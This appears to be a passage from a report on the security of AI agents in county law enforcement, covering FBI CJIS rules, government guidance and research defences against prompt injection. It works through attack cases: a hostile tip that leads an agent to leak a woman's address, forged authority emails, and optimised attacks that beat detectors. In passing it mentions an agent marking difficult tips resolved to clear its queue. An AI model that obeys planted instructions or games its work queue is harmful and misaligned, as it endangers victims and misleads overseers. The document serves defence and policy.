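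OWASP suggests giving an account access to a view, a version of a database table that contains only selected fields. The county could give the overnight agent a view with names, dates of birth and case numbers but no addresses or report narratives. The model might still follow the hostile tip, and the database would still run the search, but the man would learn only that the woman appears in a case. That could also put her at risk, though much less than her address would. The agent would also become less useful, because deputies often find the connection they need in the narrative of an old report.

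Segmentation, which divides a network into parts with controlled connections between them, limits how far an attacker can get if he takes over the agent's server. Logs help victims as well as investigators. If the agent emails a woman's address to a stranger, the sheriff can warn her the same morning if the log records the email's recipient and contents and someone reads it in time.

Counties do not yet have a finished US government list of security controls adapted to agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing one from its existing catalogue of controls. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was renamed in October 2026 after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans separate guidance for single agents and for groups of agents, but the only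 outline on the page so far covers predictive AI.

For now, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, six agencies in all, recommend least privilege, segmentation and monitoring, and say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A county that followed this advice strictly could let an agent sort its supply orders but not search warrant files, because that work is sensitive and not low-risk. David C leaves more room for judgement, but says that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

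## What the rules for criminal justice data require of agents

The FBI controls access to NCIC and sets the conditions for it in the CJIS Security Policy. An agency that misuses the data can lose its connection, and the people responsible may face criminal charges. The FBI therefore has more power over a sheriff than the six cyber agencies that advise organisations to keep AI agents away from sensitive work, because those agencies cannot enforce their advice.

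### Who the policy binds

The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy Version 6.0* (2024) applies to every organisation, including private contractors, that has access to criminal justice information (CJI) or runs systems that process, store or transmit it. States and counties may add stricter rules but may not relax the policy.

CJI is data that comes from the FBI's CJIS Division, and it stays CJI when copied. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *CJIS Technical Audit 5.9.5 v2.0* (2026), a questionnaire for local agencies, states that the policy still covers data copied from an FBI or state system into a local records system. The policy would therefore cover the county agent even if it could search only local reports, as long as one of them contained a pasted NCIC result.

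The definition leaves out a lot of the data an attacker might want. For example, the woman targeted by the hostile tip gave the sheriff her address. The FBI did not supply it, so it probably isn't CJI, although it may be stored in the same database. Its protection would depend on state privacy law and the sheriff's own rules.

In each state, one agency manages the connection to the FBI's systems. Its CJIS Systems Officer approves access and enforces the policy, and the state may not outsource this role. Each local agency has its own security officer. Contractors sign a standard security addendum, and each of their employees must sign it before getting access, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *CJIS Policy & Documents* (2024).

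### The provisions closest to an agent

The FBI released version 6.1 of the policy on 26 June 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin* (2026) summarises the changes, and none of them mentions AI, agents or prompt injection. Most of the changes correct cross-references, make the wording consistent, or revise rules on matters such as training and encryption. Version 6.0 lists more than 150 security controls, and none of their titles refers to AI or agents.

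The FBI writes that its protections apply "regardless of the implementation architecture", so the county has to protect a warrant record whether a clerk or an AI agent runs the query.

One provision that comes close to describing an agent requires the local security officer to ensure that "no unauthorized individuals or processes" have access to the approved equipment and software. A process is a running program, so this would cover an agent that someone connected without permission. But the county authorised its own agent, and the provision doesn't address an authorised process that starts following a stranger's instructions.

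The California bulletin's training rules define a general user as "a user, but not a process". They therefore require a clerk, but not an agent, to learn about social engineering, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up information or access. The bulletin lists no equivalent test for processes such as the agent.

Other rules rely on whoever handles a record to judge why someone wants it. The FBI requires users to give a reason for any criminal history search if an administrator asks for one. When the county agent searches overnight, its reason comes from the tip, which an attacker may have written.

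The FBI also divides NCIC into restricted and non-restricted files. The restricted files include those on gangs, violent people and past protection orders. In the FBI's example, a man asks the police whether his new neighbour has an outstanding warrant. NCIC returns a warrant, which is non-restricted, and a record from the Threat Screening Center File, which is restricted. The police tell him only about the warrant. An agent that answers email for a warrant desk would have to separate the two kinds of record in every reply, and planted text could cause it to send the restricted records as well.

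Version 6.1 may help after an incident because, as the California Department of Justice explains, agencies should report a suspected incident immediately instead of waiting to confirm it. That suits prompt injection, which can be hard to confirm. But the Texas Department of Public Safety, on a security page that also covers version 6.1, still tells agencies that suspect an incident to call "immediately once confirmed".

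### What an auditor would look for

The Texas Department of Public Safety will use an older version of the rules, 5.9.5 from July 2024, for all audits until 31 March 2027. Its questionnaire refers to a three-year audit cycle, so an agent that a county installs just after one audit could run for almost three years before the next.

Under the FBI's timetable, auditors can already sanction an agency over the requirements that predate the recent revision and over the highest-priority new ones. These include least privilege, account management and input validation. The other new requirements, including developer testing and supplier reviews, are in a trial period until 30 September 2027. An agency should already be working on them, but the FBI will not yet penalise it for falling short.

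Most questions in the opening sections of the Texas questionnaire require a yes or no answer with supporting documents. For one question, the agency must list every application that handles CJI and indicate whether its access is direct or indirect. The county agent would be on that list, but the agency would not have to state there whether an application contains a language model or reads text from the public.

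The Texas Department of Public Safety's questions about logs are more demanding. It expects each log entry to record what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and the identity of the "individuals or entities" involved. Agencies must review their logs at least weekly and keep them for at least a year. The county could meet these requirements with entries that name only the agent's service account, and without keeping the agent's context.

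An auditor might object to the agent's service account because every deputy's questions go through it, which makes it look like a shared account. Texas policy is for agencies to eliminate shared accounts where possible and otherwise to change the password when someone leaves the group. The county could argue that this rule doesn't apply because no deputy knows the agent's password.

A weekly log review is probably the part of the audit most relevant to an attack, because a reviewer could notice a search for a woman with no connection to any case. But the reviewer would have to spot that search among a week of valid queries, and by then the attacker would have had the woman's address for days.

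### What "CJIS-compliant" means on a product

TRULEO's phrase "CJIS-compliant environments" describes the computers around its agents, but a buyer could easily take it as a statement about the agents themselves.

The Texas audit examines an agency, including its staff, contracts, settings and every system it uses for CJI. The same product could pass in one county and contribute to a failure in another where clerks share a login. The Texas Department of Public Safety gives a similar warning about fingerprint scanners. The FBI lists devices that meet its standard for capturing prints, but being listed "does not mean these devices are CJIS compliant".

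If the claim is true, the vendor should be able to meet its share of the policy, such as having its employees sign the addendum, encrypting data and keeping logs. These are worthwhile protections against thieves and careless staff. The claim does not establish how often a hostile tip would succeed, because a vendor could meet these requirements without testing for that.

A county could ask the vendor which version of the policy the claim refers to, who checked it, and whether it covers the company that hosts the model. It would have to ask for attack results separately. The IJIS Institute, a US nonprofit that works on technology for justice and public safety agencies, published a guide in August 2026 on judging the security evidence that online software vendors provide. The institute's *Publications* describes the guide as a practical method for buyers, security staff and lawyers.

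### The joint guidance of May 2026

Agents are the whole subject of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

| Category | What the agencies describe | Possible example at the warrant desk |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker uses its identity | The job that sorts tips can also search every warrant |
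| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, outdated permissions or weak separation between systems | A contractor's scheduling add-on gains access to case files |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, misleads people or obeys an attacker | The agent marks difficult tips as resolved to clear its queue |
| Structural | Errors or attacks spread between connected agents and tools | A second agent treats the first one's invented summary as fact |
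| Accountability | Nobody can trace an outcome to the decision that caused it | The log shows a search but not what prompted it |

The agencies describe prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models and also list it among the behaviour risks, but they don't give it its own category. In one example, a phishing email causes an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware. The agencies recommend filters, a clear priority order for instructions, and agents that consider how trustworthy each source is. They expect input controls to "partially mitigate" many common risks.

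They rely more on people for serious actions. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, such as sending data out of the network or deleting critical records, and the agent should have no say. If the county followed this, a person would have to approve each email to an outside address and, if the agent could cancel warrants, each cancellation.

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would exclude work with criminal records, because the FBI justifies its extra controls on criminal histories by saying they are sensitive. It may also exclude sorting tips, since tips are private too.

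The rest of the document is harder to reconcile with such a strict limit. The agencies explain how to approve high-stakes actions and issue temporary credentials for privileged ones, which would be unnecessary if agents did only trivial work. They also recommend giving an agent more access and independence in stages. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) leaves out the limit to low-risk tasks in its notice about the guidance, and advises against "broad or unrestricted access" to sensitive data. A sheriff could cite the notice to defend a narrow, supervised agent, but the full text offers much less support, particularly for an agent that searches warrants overnight and emails the results.

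None of this guidance binds the sheriff. The agencies "strongly recommend" their measures but say that the material is general and isn't legal advice. The FBI is not one of its authors. Still, a state's CJIS agency may impose stricter measures than the FBI's, so it could make parts of the guidance conditions for access. After an attack, a victim's lawyer could also use the guidance to argue that the sheriff had been warned.

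### Other guidance, and how slowly the rules change

The IJIS Institute has written for this field more directly than most organizations. Its 2026 publications include a paper on agents in justice and public safety, with a roadmap for adopting them, and introductions to AI security and human oversight. Agencies are not required to follow this guidance.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) is a longer official report, but its main chapters cover surveillance, forensic analysis, predictive policing and risk assessment. It notes that criminal justice organisations were only beginning to deploy generative AI.

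Australia has gone further for its own government agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* sets criteria that include monitoring agents in real time, giving people a way to intervene before an agent does something irreversible or high-risk, and documenting who is accountable for an agent's decisions.

Some US states add their own requirements to the FBI's, as Texas does in a supplement to the policy. The AI section on the Texas Department of Public Safety's security page is about criminals who use AI for phishing and fake voices or videos. Its advice to confirm sensitive requests through a second trusted channel would also help against an email forged to look like it came from a neighbouring sheriff, if a person at the warrant desk confirmed the request. Local departments may just refer back to the FBI's rules. *Police Department Policy*, a Florida department's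 order on AI tools such as ChatGPT and Axon's report writer, begins its procedures with CJIS security.

A binding rule on agents is most likely to come through NIST, whose control overlays for agents are still unfinished. The FBI has aligned its policy with NIST's general catalogue of controls, so its advisory board could adopt additions from that catalogue fairly easily. Enforcement would take longer. The board approved the changes for version 6.0 in June 2024, and agencies will face no penalty over many of them until October 2027. At that pace, a rule on agents approved in early 2027 would become enforceable in 2030. However, if the FBI gives a control its highest priority, auditors can enforce it as soon as it is published. Local agencies can also propose changes to the board themselves, and Texas provides a form for this.

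### Who would answer for an attack

Suppose a wanted man's tip makes the county agent email him his own warrant record. Four organisations had some control over what happened:

| Organisation | What it controlled | What it would answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The sheriff's office | The agent's tools, permissions and users | Complying with the policy and reporting the violation |
| The vendor | The software around the model, and its safeguards | Its duties under the security addendum and the contract |
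| The state agency | The connection to the state switch and NCIC | Approving access and enforcing the policy |
| The model's developer | The model's training | Its contract with the vendor, and the policy if it handles CJI |

The sheriff's office would be held responsible first. In a companion document to version 6.0, the FBI (2024) writes that "the Agency is always ultimately accountable" for compliance, even when a cloud provider does the technical work. Under the policy's security addendum (FBI, 2024), the office would also have to report the violation to the state's CJIS Systems Officer and the FBI's director.

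The addendum requires a contractor to maintain a security programme that meets the current policy and all later versions, so a future FBI rule on agents would bind a vendor that had already signed. Until then, a vendor could comply fully with the policy and still sell an agent that follows malicious instructions in a tip. The county would need a contract that covers such attacks, for instance by requiring the vendor to pay for the investigation.

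The state agency would have to explain why it approved the connection. The FBI gives the CJIS Systems Officer "ultimate responsibility" for the security of CJIS systems in the state, which overlaps with the sheriff's ultimate accountability for his own compliance. In practice, the state would probably investigate the county and could cut off its access.

The model developer's obligations are the hardest to determine. If the vendor sends warrant records to a model on the developer's servers, the developer is processing CJI, and the policy should apply to it as it does to any other contractor. If the county runs an open-weight model on its own machine, the developer never receives the records and has probably made no promise to anyone involved. The FBI's companion document assigns responsibility for each requirement to the state or the FBI, the local agency, the cloud provider, or the agency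 and provider together. It has no separate category for the developer of a model used in the provider's product.

A clerk who jailbreaks the agent by lying to it to get an address has misused the system herself, and she could lose her job or face prosecution, as has happened to officers who misused databases. The sheriff's office would still have to explain why the agent's account could open files that her own account could not.

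These rules determine who has to comply, report and accept sanctions, but a court would have to decide under state and federal law who compensates a person harmed by a disclosure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations deploying an agent to define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. For the county, that would mean agreeing with the vendor, before the first tip arrives, on who will preserve the agent's context, who can switch the agent off at night, and who will warn the people whose records it has sent out.

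## Defences built for agents

The FBI's rules don't require anyone to test an agent against a hostile tip, so the sheriff and the vendor have to choose their own defences. One approach is to detect hostile text or train the model to ignore it. Another is to assume that some will get through and limit what the agent can do afterwards.

### Filters that remove instructions

A filter reads untrusted content before the agent's model does. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model that deletes planted instructions and passes on the rest of the text. DataFilter receives the agent's task along with the document, because deleting every command would also remove useful text, such as an emailed to-do list. The researchers trained it on documents with and without simulated attacks, each paired with the correct cleaned version.

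Across three benchmarks, DataFilter cut the average attack success rate from over 40% to about 2%, counting only the most successful kind of attack in each. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by about 1%. A vendor could put the filter in front of any commercial model, because it doesn't require changing the model.

The researchers did not test DataFilter against attacks that software had optimised to get past it, and they acknowledge that the most advanced of these attacks can break all existing defences. A tip might get past the filter with much less effort. The researchers designed it on the assumption that planted text gives commands, but the hostile tip in the worked example describes the search for the woman as normal procedure.

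Marking where untrusted content begins and ends is a cheaper method. An attacker who knows the markers can imitate them, so Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, had software pick a pair at random for each request. If there are n possible pairs and an attack that guesses wrongly still works with probability p, the overall chance of success is

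1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p.

With 100 pairs of markers and a 5% chance that the model obeys text correctly marked as untrusted, an attack has a 5.95% chance of success. Adding pairs reduces only the chance that an attacker guesses the right one, so most of the remaining risk comes from the model obeying correctly marked text. The tests used older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Random markers may also do little against forged records, since Choi and colleagues found that models often accepted these even when the punctuation was wrong.

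### Ten attacks among 10,000 tips

Suppose the sheriff receives 10,000 tips, of which 10 are attacks. His filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest tips.

- Attacks flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Honest tips flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

The filter raises about 110 alarms, and about 10 of them are real. A deputy who opens a flagged tip has only a 9% chance of finding an attack, even though the filter classifies 99% of all tips correctly, because honest tips far outnumber attacks. In a test set where half the messages were attacks, 99% of the same filter's alarms would be correct, so a vendor's test results could badly mislead a buyer about how often an alarm is real.

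Whether 110 alarms are too many depends on what the sheriff does with them. If the tips arrived over a year, a deputy would have about two flagged tips a week to read, which is little work for catching nearly every attack. The deputy may grow careless, though, after weeks of false alarms. If the software deleted flagged tips automatically, the county would lose about 100 legitimate ones, and one of those might contain a wanted man's location.

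The 99% is generous, too, because a detector may be unable to recognise some kinds of attack at all.

### Attacks that look like ordinary business

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (May 2026) argue that looking for instructions inside data doesn't address the real problem. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent needs to know whether the approval is real, and it can't tell from the wording. They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether it is proper to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what conditions people share it, and an attacker can lie about any of these.

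To test detectors, the researchers created 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair were almost identical, but one falsely claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply, and the other had a neutral sentence instead of that claim. Two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, then scored every email for signs of an attack.

The researchers measured the results by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless email. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Prompt Guard got 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 got 0.59. At a tip line, a detector that performed at chance and was set to catch half of the 10 attacks would also flag about half of the honest tips, producing roughly 5,000 false alarms while catching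 five attacks.

This test was hard for the detectors because they saw only the email, and whether the assistant should reply depended on what its user had asked for. Their developers had also trained them to find cruder attacks, such as text that tells a model to ignore its instructions. The detectors may still catch those attacks, but a sheriff could not rely on them to spot a false claim of authority.

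Training the model itself produced mixed results. The researchers compared Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, with SecAlign, a version of it that Meta trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, and so had not authorised any replies, Llama replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and SecAlign to 88.2%. On a separate set of 4,300 attacks written by people, neither model sent an email, but Llama warned the user in 89.8% of cases and SecAlign in 54.6%. A model can therefore learn to resist familiar attacks and become worse at judging what its user has authorised, though results from one model do not show that this usually happens.

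A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, obeyed fewer than 1% of the original emails. The researchers then had a second copy of the model rewrite the emails using detailed feedback, with up to 45 attempts per scenario, and the attack worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. The attacking copy could see this feedback and the agent's rules, and a stranger using a tip form would see neither. But some of the finished emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

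Clear rules helped when nobody was attacking. In another test, a colleague's message contained one request that the agent could carry out and another that needed approval. GPT-5.4 carried out the request that needed approval in 34% of cases, and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user explicitly said that outside communication needed approval, GPT-5.4 stopped doing this, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%. A sheriff should therefore write down what the agent is forbidden to do as well as what it is allowed to do, even though an attacker may find a way round the rule.

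### How far "always" follows

The "always" in the paper's title rests on a short proof. Imagine two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which an action is proper and another in which an attacker has faked the same appearance. Let p be the probability that the agent acts. Since it cannot tell the situations apart, p is the same in both. It carries out the attack with probability p and refuses the proper request with probability 1 − p, and

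p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of these error rates must therefore be 50% or more. Making the agent more cautious lowers one rate only by raising the other.

The proof is sound, but it applies only if two such situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian write in their appendix that they have not proved that such situations exist for every use of an agent, and that further verification can remove the ambiguity. They expect the problem to become more common as agents gain independence, which is a reasonable forecast but not part of the proof.

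When an email that appears to come from a neighbouring sheriff's office asks whether a man is wanted, an agent that sees only the text cannot reliably tell a real request from a careful forgery. The desk can keep the answer from a stranger who forges such an email by answering only requests that arrive over Nlets, the police message network, or by sending its reply to an address from its own directory. An attacker who had taken over the other office's account could still get the answer.

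An anonymous tip is much harder to verify because nobody can check who sent it. But the county doesn't have to let an agent act on it. If the agent that reads tips has no search or email tools, it cannot carry out a search planted in a tip, though it cannot carry out legitimate searches either. So "always" is too strong for agents in general, but it is a fair warning about any agent that has to take risky actions based on claims it cannot check.

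### A plan that the tip cannot change

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads untrusted content. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its parts. Suppose a deputy asks the county agent to check the people named in last night's tips for warrants and email the results to the morning sergeant. With CaMeL, this would happen as follows:

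1. A planning model reads the deputy's request but none of the tips. It writes a short program that fetches the tips, gets a name and date of birth from each, queries the warrant files and emails the matches to the sergeant.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program line by line. It fetches the tips and labels each one with its source and with the people who may see it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads a tip and returns a name and a date of birth. The interpreter stores these as data, and they keep the tip's label.
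4. Before the warrant query, the interpreter runs a rule that checks the tool, the values going into it and their labels. The county has decided that a name from a tip may go into a warrant query, so the query runs.
5. Before the email, another rule checks that the recipient came from the deputy's request and may see the results. The sergeant passes both checks.

The hostile tip never reaches the planning model, so it cannot add a search for the woman's address or an email to the man. It can only corrupt the answer in step 3. If the second model returns the woman's name, the software checks her for a warrant and sends the result to the sergeant, who may wonder why she is on the list. The tip could also make that model leave out the wanted man's name. He would then go unchecked, and the omission would not break any rule about data leaving the office.

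*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, with comparable performance on the tasks. Tallam and Miller (2025) say in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that it completes only 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, because by default it refuses any tool call that contains untrusted data. That default would block the warrant query in step 4 unless the county wrote an exception. Tallam and Miller work for a security company and propose additions to CaMeL, so they have some interest in finding weaknesses in it, but the default rule does make uncompleted tasks likely.

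The fixed plan also makes the agent much less useful in investigations. A detective may want to search for an address because a report has just mentioned it, but CaMeL's planner has to write its program before the agent opens any report. Wang and colleagues, who built DataFilter, similarly object that this kind of defence becomes less useful when data has to influence the next step.

CaMeL also adds delay. It roughly doubles the number of model calls, and Tallam and Miller estimate that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds. The delay would hardly matter in an overnight job, but an officer at a traffic stop would notice it. They also point out that CaMeL treats the user's requests as trusted and does not inspect the final text. A dishonest clerk could therefore ask the planner for the search she wants, and a summary could still repeat a planted message that misleads the sergeant.

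CaMeL checks each call when it happens, so its rules cannot easily describe a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the entire plan before it starts. A rule for the warrant desk could read

AG(send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted),

where AG means "at every point on every possible path" and the arrow means "only if" the recipient is trusted. Another rule could require every plan for a traffic stop to include a warrant search. If a plan breaks a rule, the software reports the path on which this happens, and the planning model tries again. The method sometimes rejects safe plans, because it simplifies loops. It could catch a plan that skips the warrant search, but it could not catch a model that later leaves the match out of its summary.

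### Restricting tools and records

A simpler design takes tools away from the agent once it reads untrusted content. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* calls this a fence and proves that it prevents leaks beyond those in the agent's normal task. The proof assumes that trusted software follows a fixed plan, that each injection causes a single tool call, and that when the model obeys an injection does not depend on the secret data. The county agent's model chooses its tool calls as it goes, so the proof does not cover the agent in its original form.

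The software has to remove the agent's email tool before the agent reads the tip, and must not give it back later in the same run. If the agent reads the tip and opens the woman's report before losing the tool, it could send her address first. If it loses the tool after reading the tip but before opening the report, it could still leak something left in its context from earlier work. An agent that reads tips under this fence could not email anyone about them. The same proof would also hold for an agent that could do nothing at all, so the county would have to test separately whether the agent was still useful.

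A database can withhold text before it reaches the model. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025), the researchers propose marking every record as checked or unchecked and having the database enforce this rule:

∀o ∈ Q(D), ∀v ∈ D: (v ⇝ o) ⇒ ¬Unsanitized(v).

One defence would have the database return a row only if every value that contributed to it had passed a check, whatever query the model sent. This would help with stored injection, because a suspect's words in an old report would stay out of the model's context until someone had checked them.

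In an early speed test with a different kind of rule, the system added almost no delay to most queries. The researchers did not test it against attacks, and it does not yet follow data through several queries or into other tools. The protection also depends on what counts as a check. A search for suspicious phrases would let a well-worded attack through, and a county would struggle to pay people to read decades of reports.

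Silently dropping a row would be dangerous for police. If an unchecked report contained the only warning that a man had threatened deputies, the rule would hide it from an officer who relied on the agent. The software would have to notify her that it had withheld a record and let her open the original.

Labels also have to last longer than one conversation. If the agent saves a summary of a tip on Monday and reads it again on Friday, the summary should still count as untrusted. Otherwise, a stranger's claim could end up looking like the office's own record. *SPA* (2026) proposes a design that carries such labels from one request to the next.

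### A second model that checks each call

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, let the agent's model choose its own calls but have a second model check each one before it runs. The checker sees the operator's rules, the user's request, the proposed call and a short structured record of earlier steps. It does not see the original email or web page, so text planted there cannot address it directly. It asks three things:

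- Does this tool fit the agent's role?
- Does the call serve what the user asked for?
- Do the details, such as the recipient of an email, match the user's request and the work so far?

If a call fails, the checker returns the reason and the agent gets one chance to correct the call. In one test with planted instructions, agents completed 66.7% of their users' tasks when they could correct a call, but only 13.3% when the checker simply blocked it.

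With the checker, the overall attack success rate was 0.65%, and task completion fell by 1.45% on average. The most effective attack in AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-4o 45.1% of the time without the checker and 0.69% of the time with it. When there was no attack, the checker made tasks take about 1.4 times as long.

These results come mostly from well-known, hand-written attacks, and Nasr and colleagues have shown that defences with attack success rates near zero can perform badly once attackers adapt to them. The corrected call also runs without a second check. Adding another round of correction did not lower the attack success rate in the tests, but an attacker who knew about the gap could target it.

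The checker would probably stop the county agent from emailing a woman's address to a stranger, because nothing in the sheriff's rules calls for such an email. The agent's search for her is harder to judge. Overnight, the checker has no deputy's question to compare the search with, only a standing instruction to process tips, and honest tips often name more than one person. The checker isn't allowed to read the tip, because that would expose it to the attack, so it can't tell whether she is a second suspect or the sender's former partner.

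### What a human reviewer can catch

A person can notice things that a rule about formats or recipients would miss. A deputy who sees the original tip next to a proposed search may realise that the woman has nothing to do with the wanted man. The deputy can also call the sender of a suspicious request, and may remember the woman's complaint.

AI Now, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, argues that human oversight "is not enough". It warns that people tend to accept a computer's suggestions and stop examining approval requests when they face many of them under time pressure. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf demonstrated an attack on coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. When a user asked an agent to check untrusted code for security problems, text in the code could make the agent run the attacker's commands. The institute advises against using agents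 in sensitive settings such as national security and critical infrastructure.

The demonstration showed that the agents were vulnerable, but it did not measure how often reviewers fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides some evidence on this from 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the software approved actions automatically, often because the user had tired of answering prompts. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. Some incidents involved both problems. Nobody files a report when a reviewer catches a mistake, so these figures cannot show how often review works.

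A hijacked agent can also wear a reviewer down with repeated requests. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulated an agent that kept asking for approval, with no fixed rules to stop it. Even when the simulated reviewer never tired, the severe-action rate was 92.6%, because each request had a small chance of getting through. The paper proposes refusing all requests after a set number. If a deputy wrongly approved 2% of harmful requests, independently each time, an attacker limited to three requests would have about a 6% chance of getting at least one approved. A limit would also block some legitimate requests on a busy night.

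The scope of each approval matters as much as how often the deputy gives one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares approving a tool with approving an exact call. If she approves only "send an email", a hijacked agent can use that permission to send a different email first, and her own reply then fails. If she approves a particular recipient and text, the software can refuse any other message.

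Tallam and Miller suggest requiring the most approvals for actions that nobody can undo or that reach people outside the organisation, which would reduce the number of approval prompts. But at a warrant desk, searches also need attention, because a search for a victim can put her address into the agent's context.

Approval cannot help when the agent fails to do something, such as run a warrant search or include a warning in a summary, because the deputy is never asked to approve the omission. Approval also won't help much if her screen shows the same forged record that misled the model.

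### The county agent, redesigned

The county could combine several of these limits. It would give up the overnight service account's access to criminal records and run daytime searches under each deputy's own login:

1. A model with no tools reads one tip at a time and fills in a form with names, dates of birth, a place and a category from a fixed list. The software clears the context before the next tip.
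2. Ordinary software checks the format of each field and puts the form beside the original tip in a queue. It alerts the deputy on duty to urgent tips, up to a nightly limit.
3. A deputy reads the tip and chooses the searches. The screen shows her the exact name and database, and she enters a case number or a reason.
4. The software runs those searches under her login and shows her the databases' full replies. Warrant matches and warnings about violence therefore reach her without passing through a model.
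5. If she wants a summary of long reports, another model writes one as plain text, with no links or images. It has no email, web or search tools, and the original warnings stay above its summary.
6. For a reply to another agency, the software fills a template from fixed fields. A clerk checks it and sends it to an address from the county's own directory.

Under this design, the man who sends the hostile tip might still get his former partner's name onto the form. The deputy can ignore it, and if she runs the search, the partner's address appears only on her screen. A stranger who forges a request from a neighbouring sheriff does not receive the reply, because it goes to that sheriff's real address. A dishonest clerk can open only what her login allows, although she could still type a false reason, as officers do now.

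Some attacks would still work. A tip could cause the first model to leave out a name or choose the wrong category, and a tired deputy might not read the original. A suspect's words in an old report could distort the summary, and an officer in a hurry might skip the warning above it. The reports and the untrusted words in them still enter the same context, but the model reading them cannot send anything out, which removes one of the three conditions an outsider needs to steal data.

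The county would lose most of the overnight work it bought the agent to do:

| Task | Original county agent | Redesigned system |
|---|---|---|
| Check a name from a tip at 2 a.m. | Searches within minutes | Waits for a deputy to approve the search |
| Follow a lead from one report to another | Chooses the next search itself | The deputy chooses each search |
| Answer another agency at night | Sends an email itself | A person on duty has to send it |
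| Notice that two tips describe the same car | Can compare them in its context | Only if ordinary software matches a field such as the plate number |
| Search files that the user cannot open | Can do so through its service account | Cannot |

Some of these losses could affect an arrest. If someone reports at 2 a.m. that a wanted man is at his cousin's house, the man may have left before a deputy approves the search. The county could put someone on duty overnight to approve urgent searches, but it would have to pay for the shift.

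The redesigned system is barely an agent in the sense used so far, because neither of its models chooses a tool. It would still save deputies some of the time they spend reading tips and old reports, but they would have to do nearly all the searching themselves.
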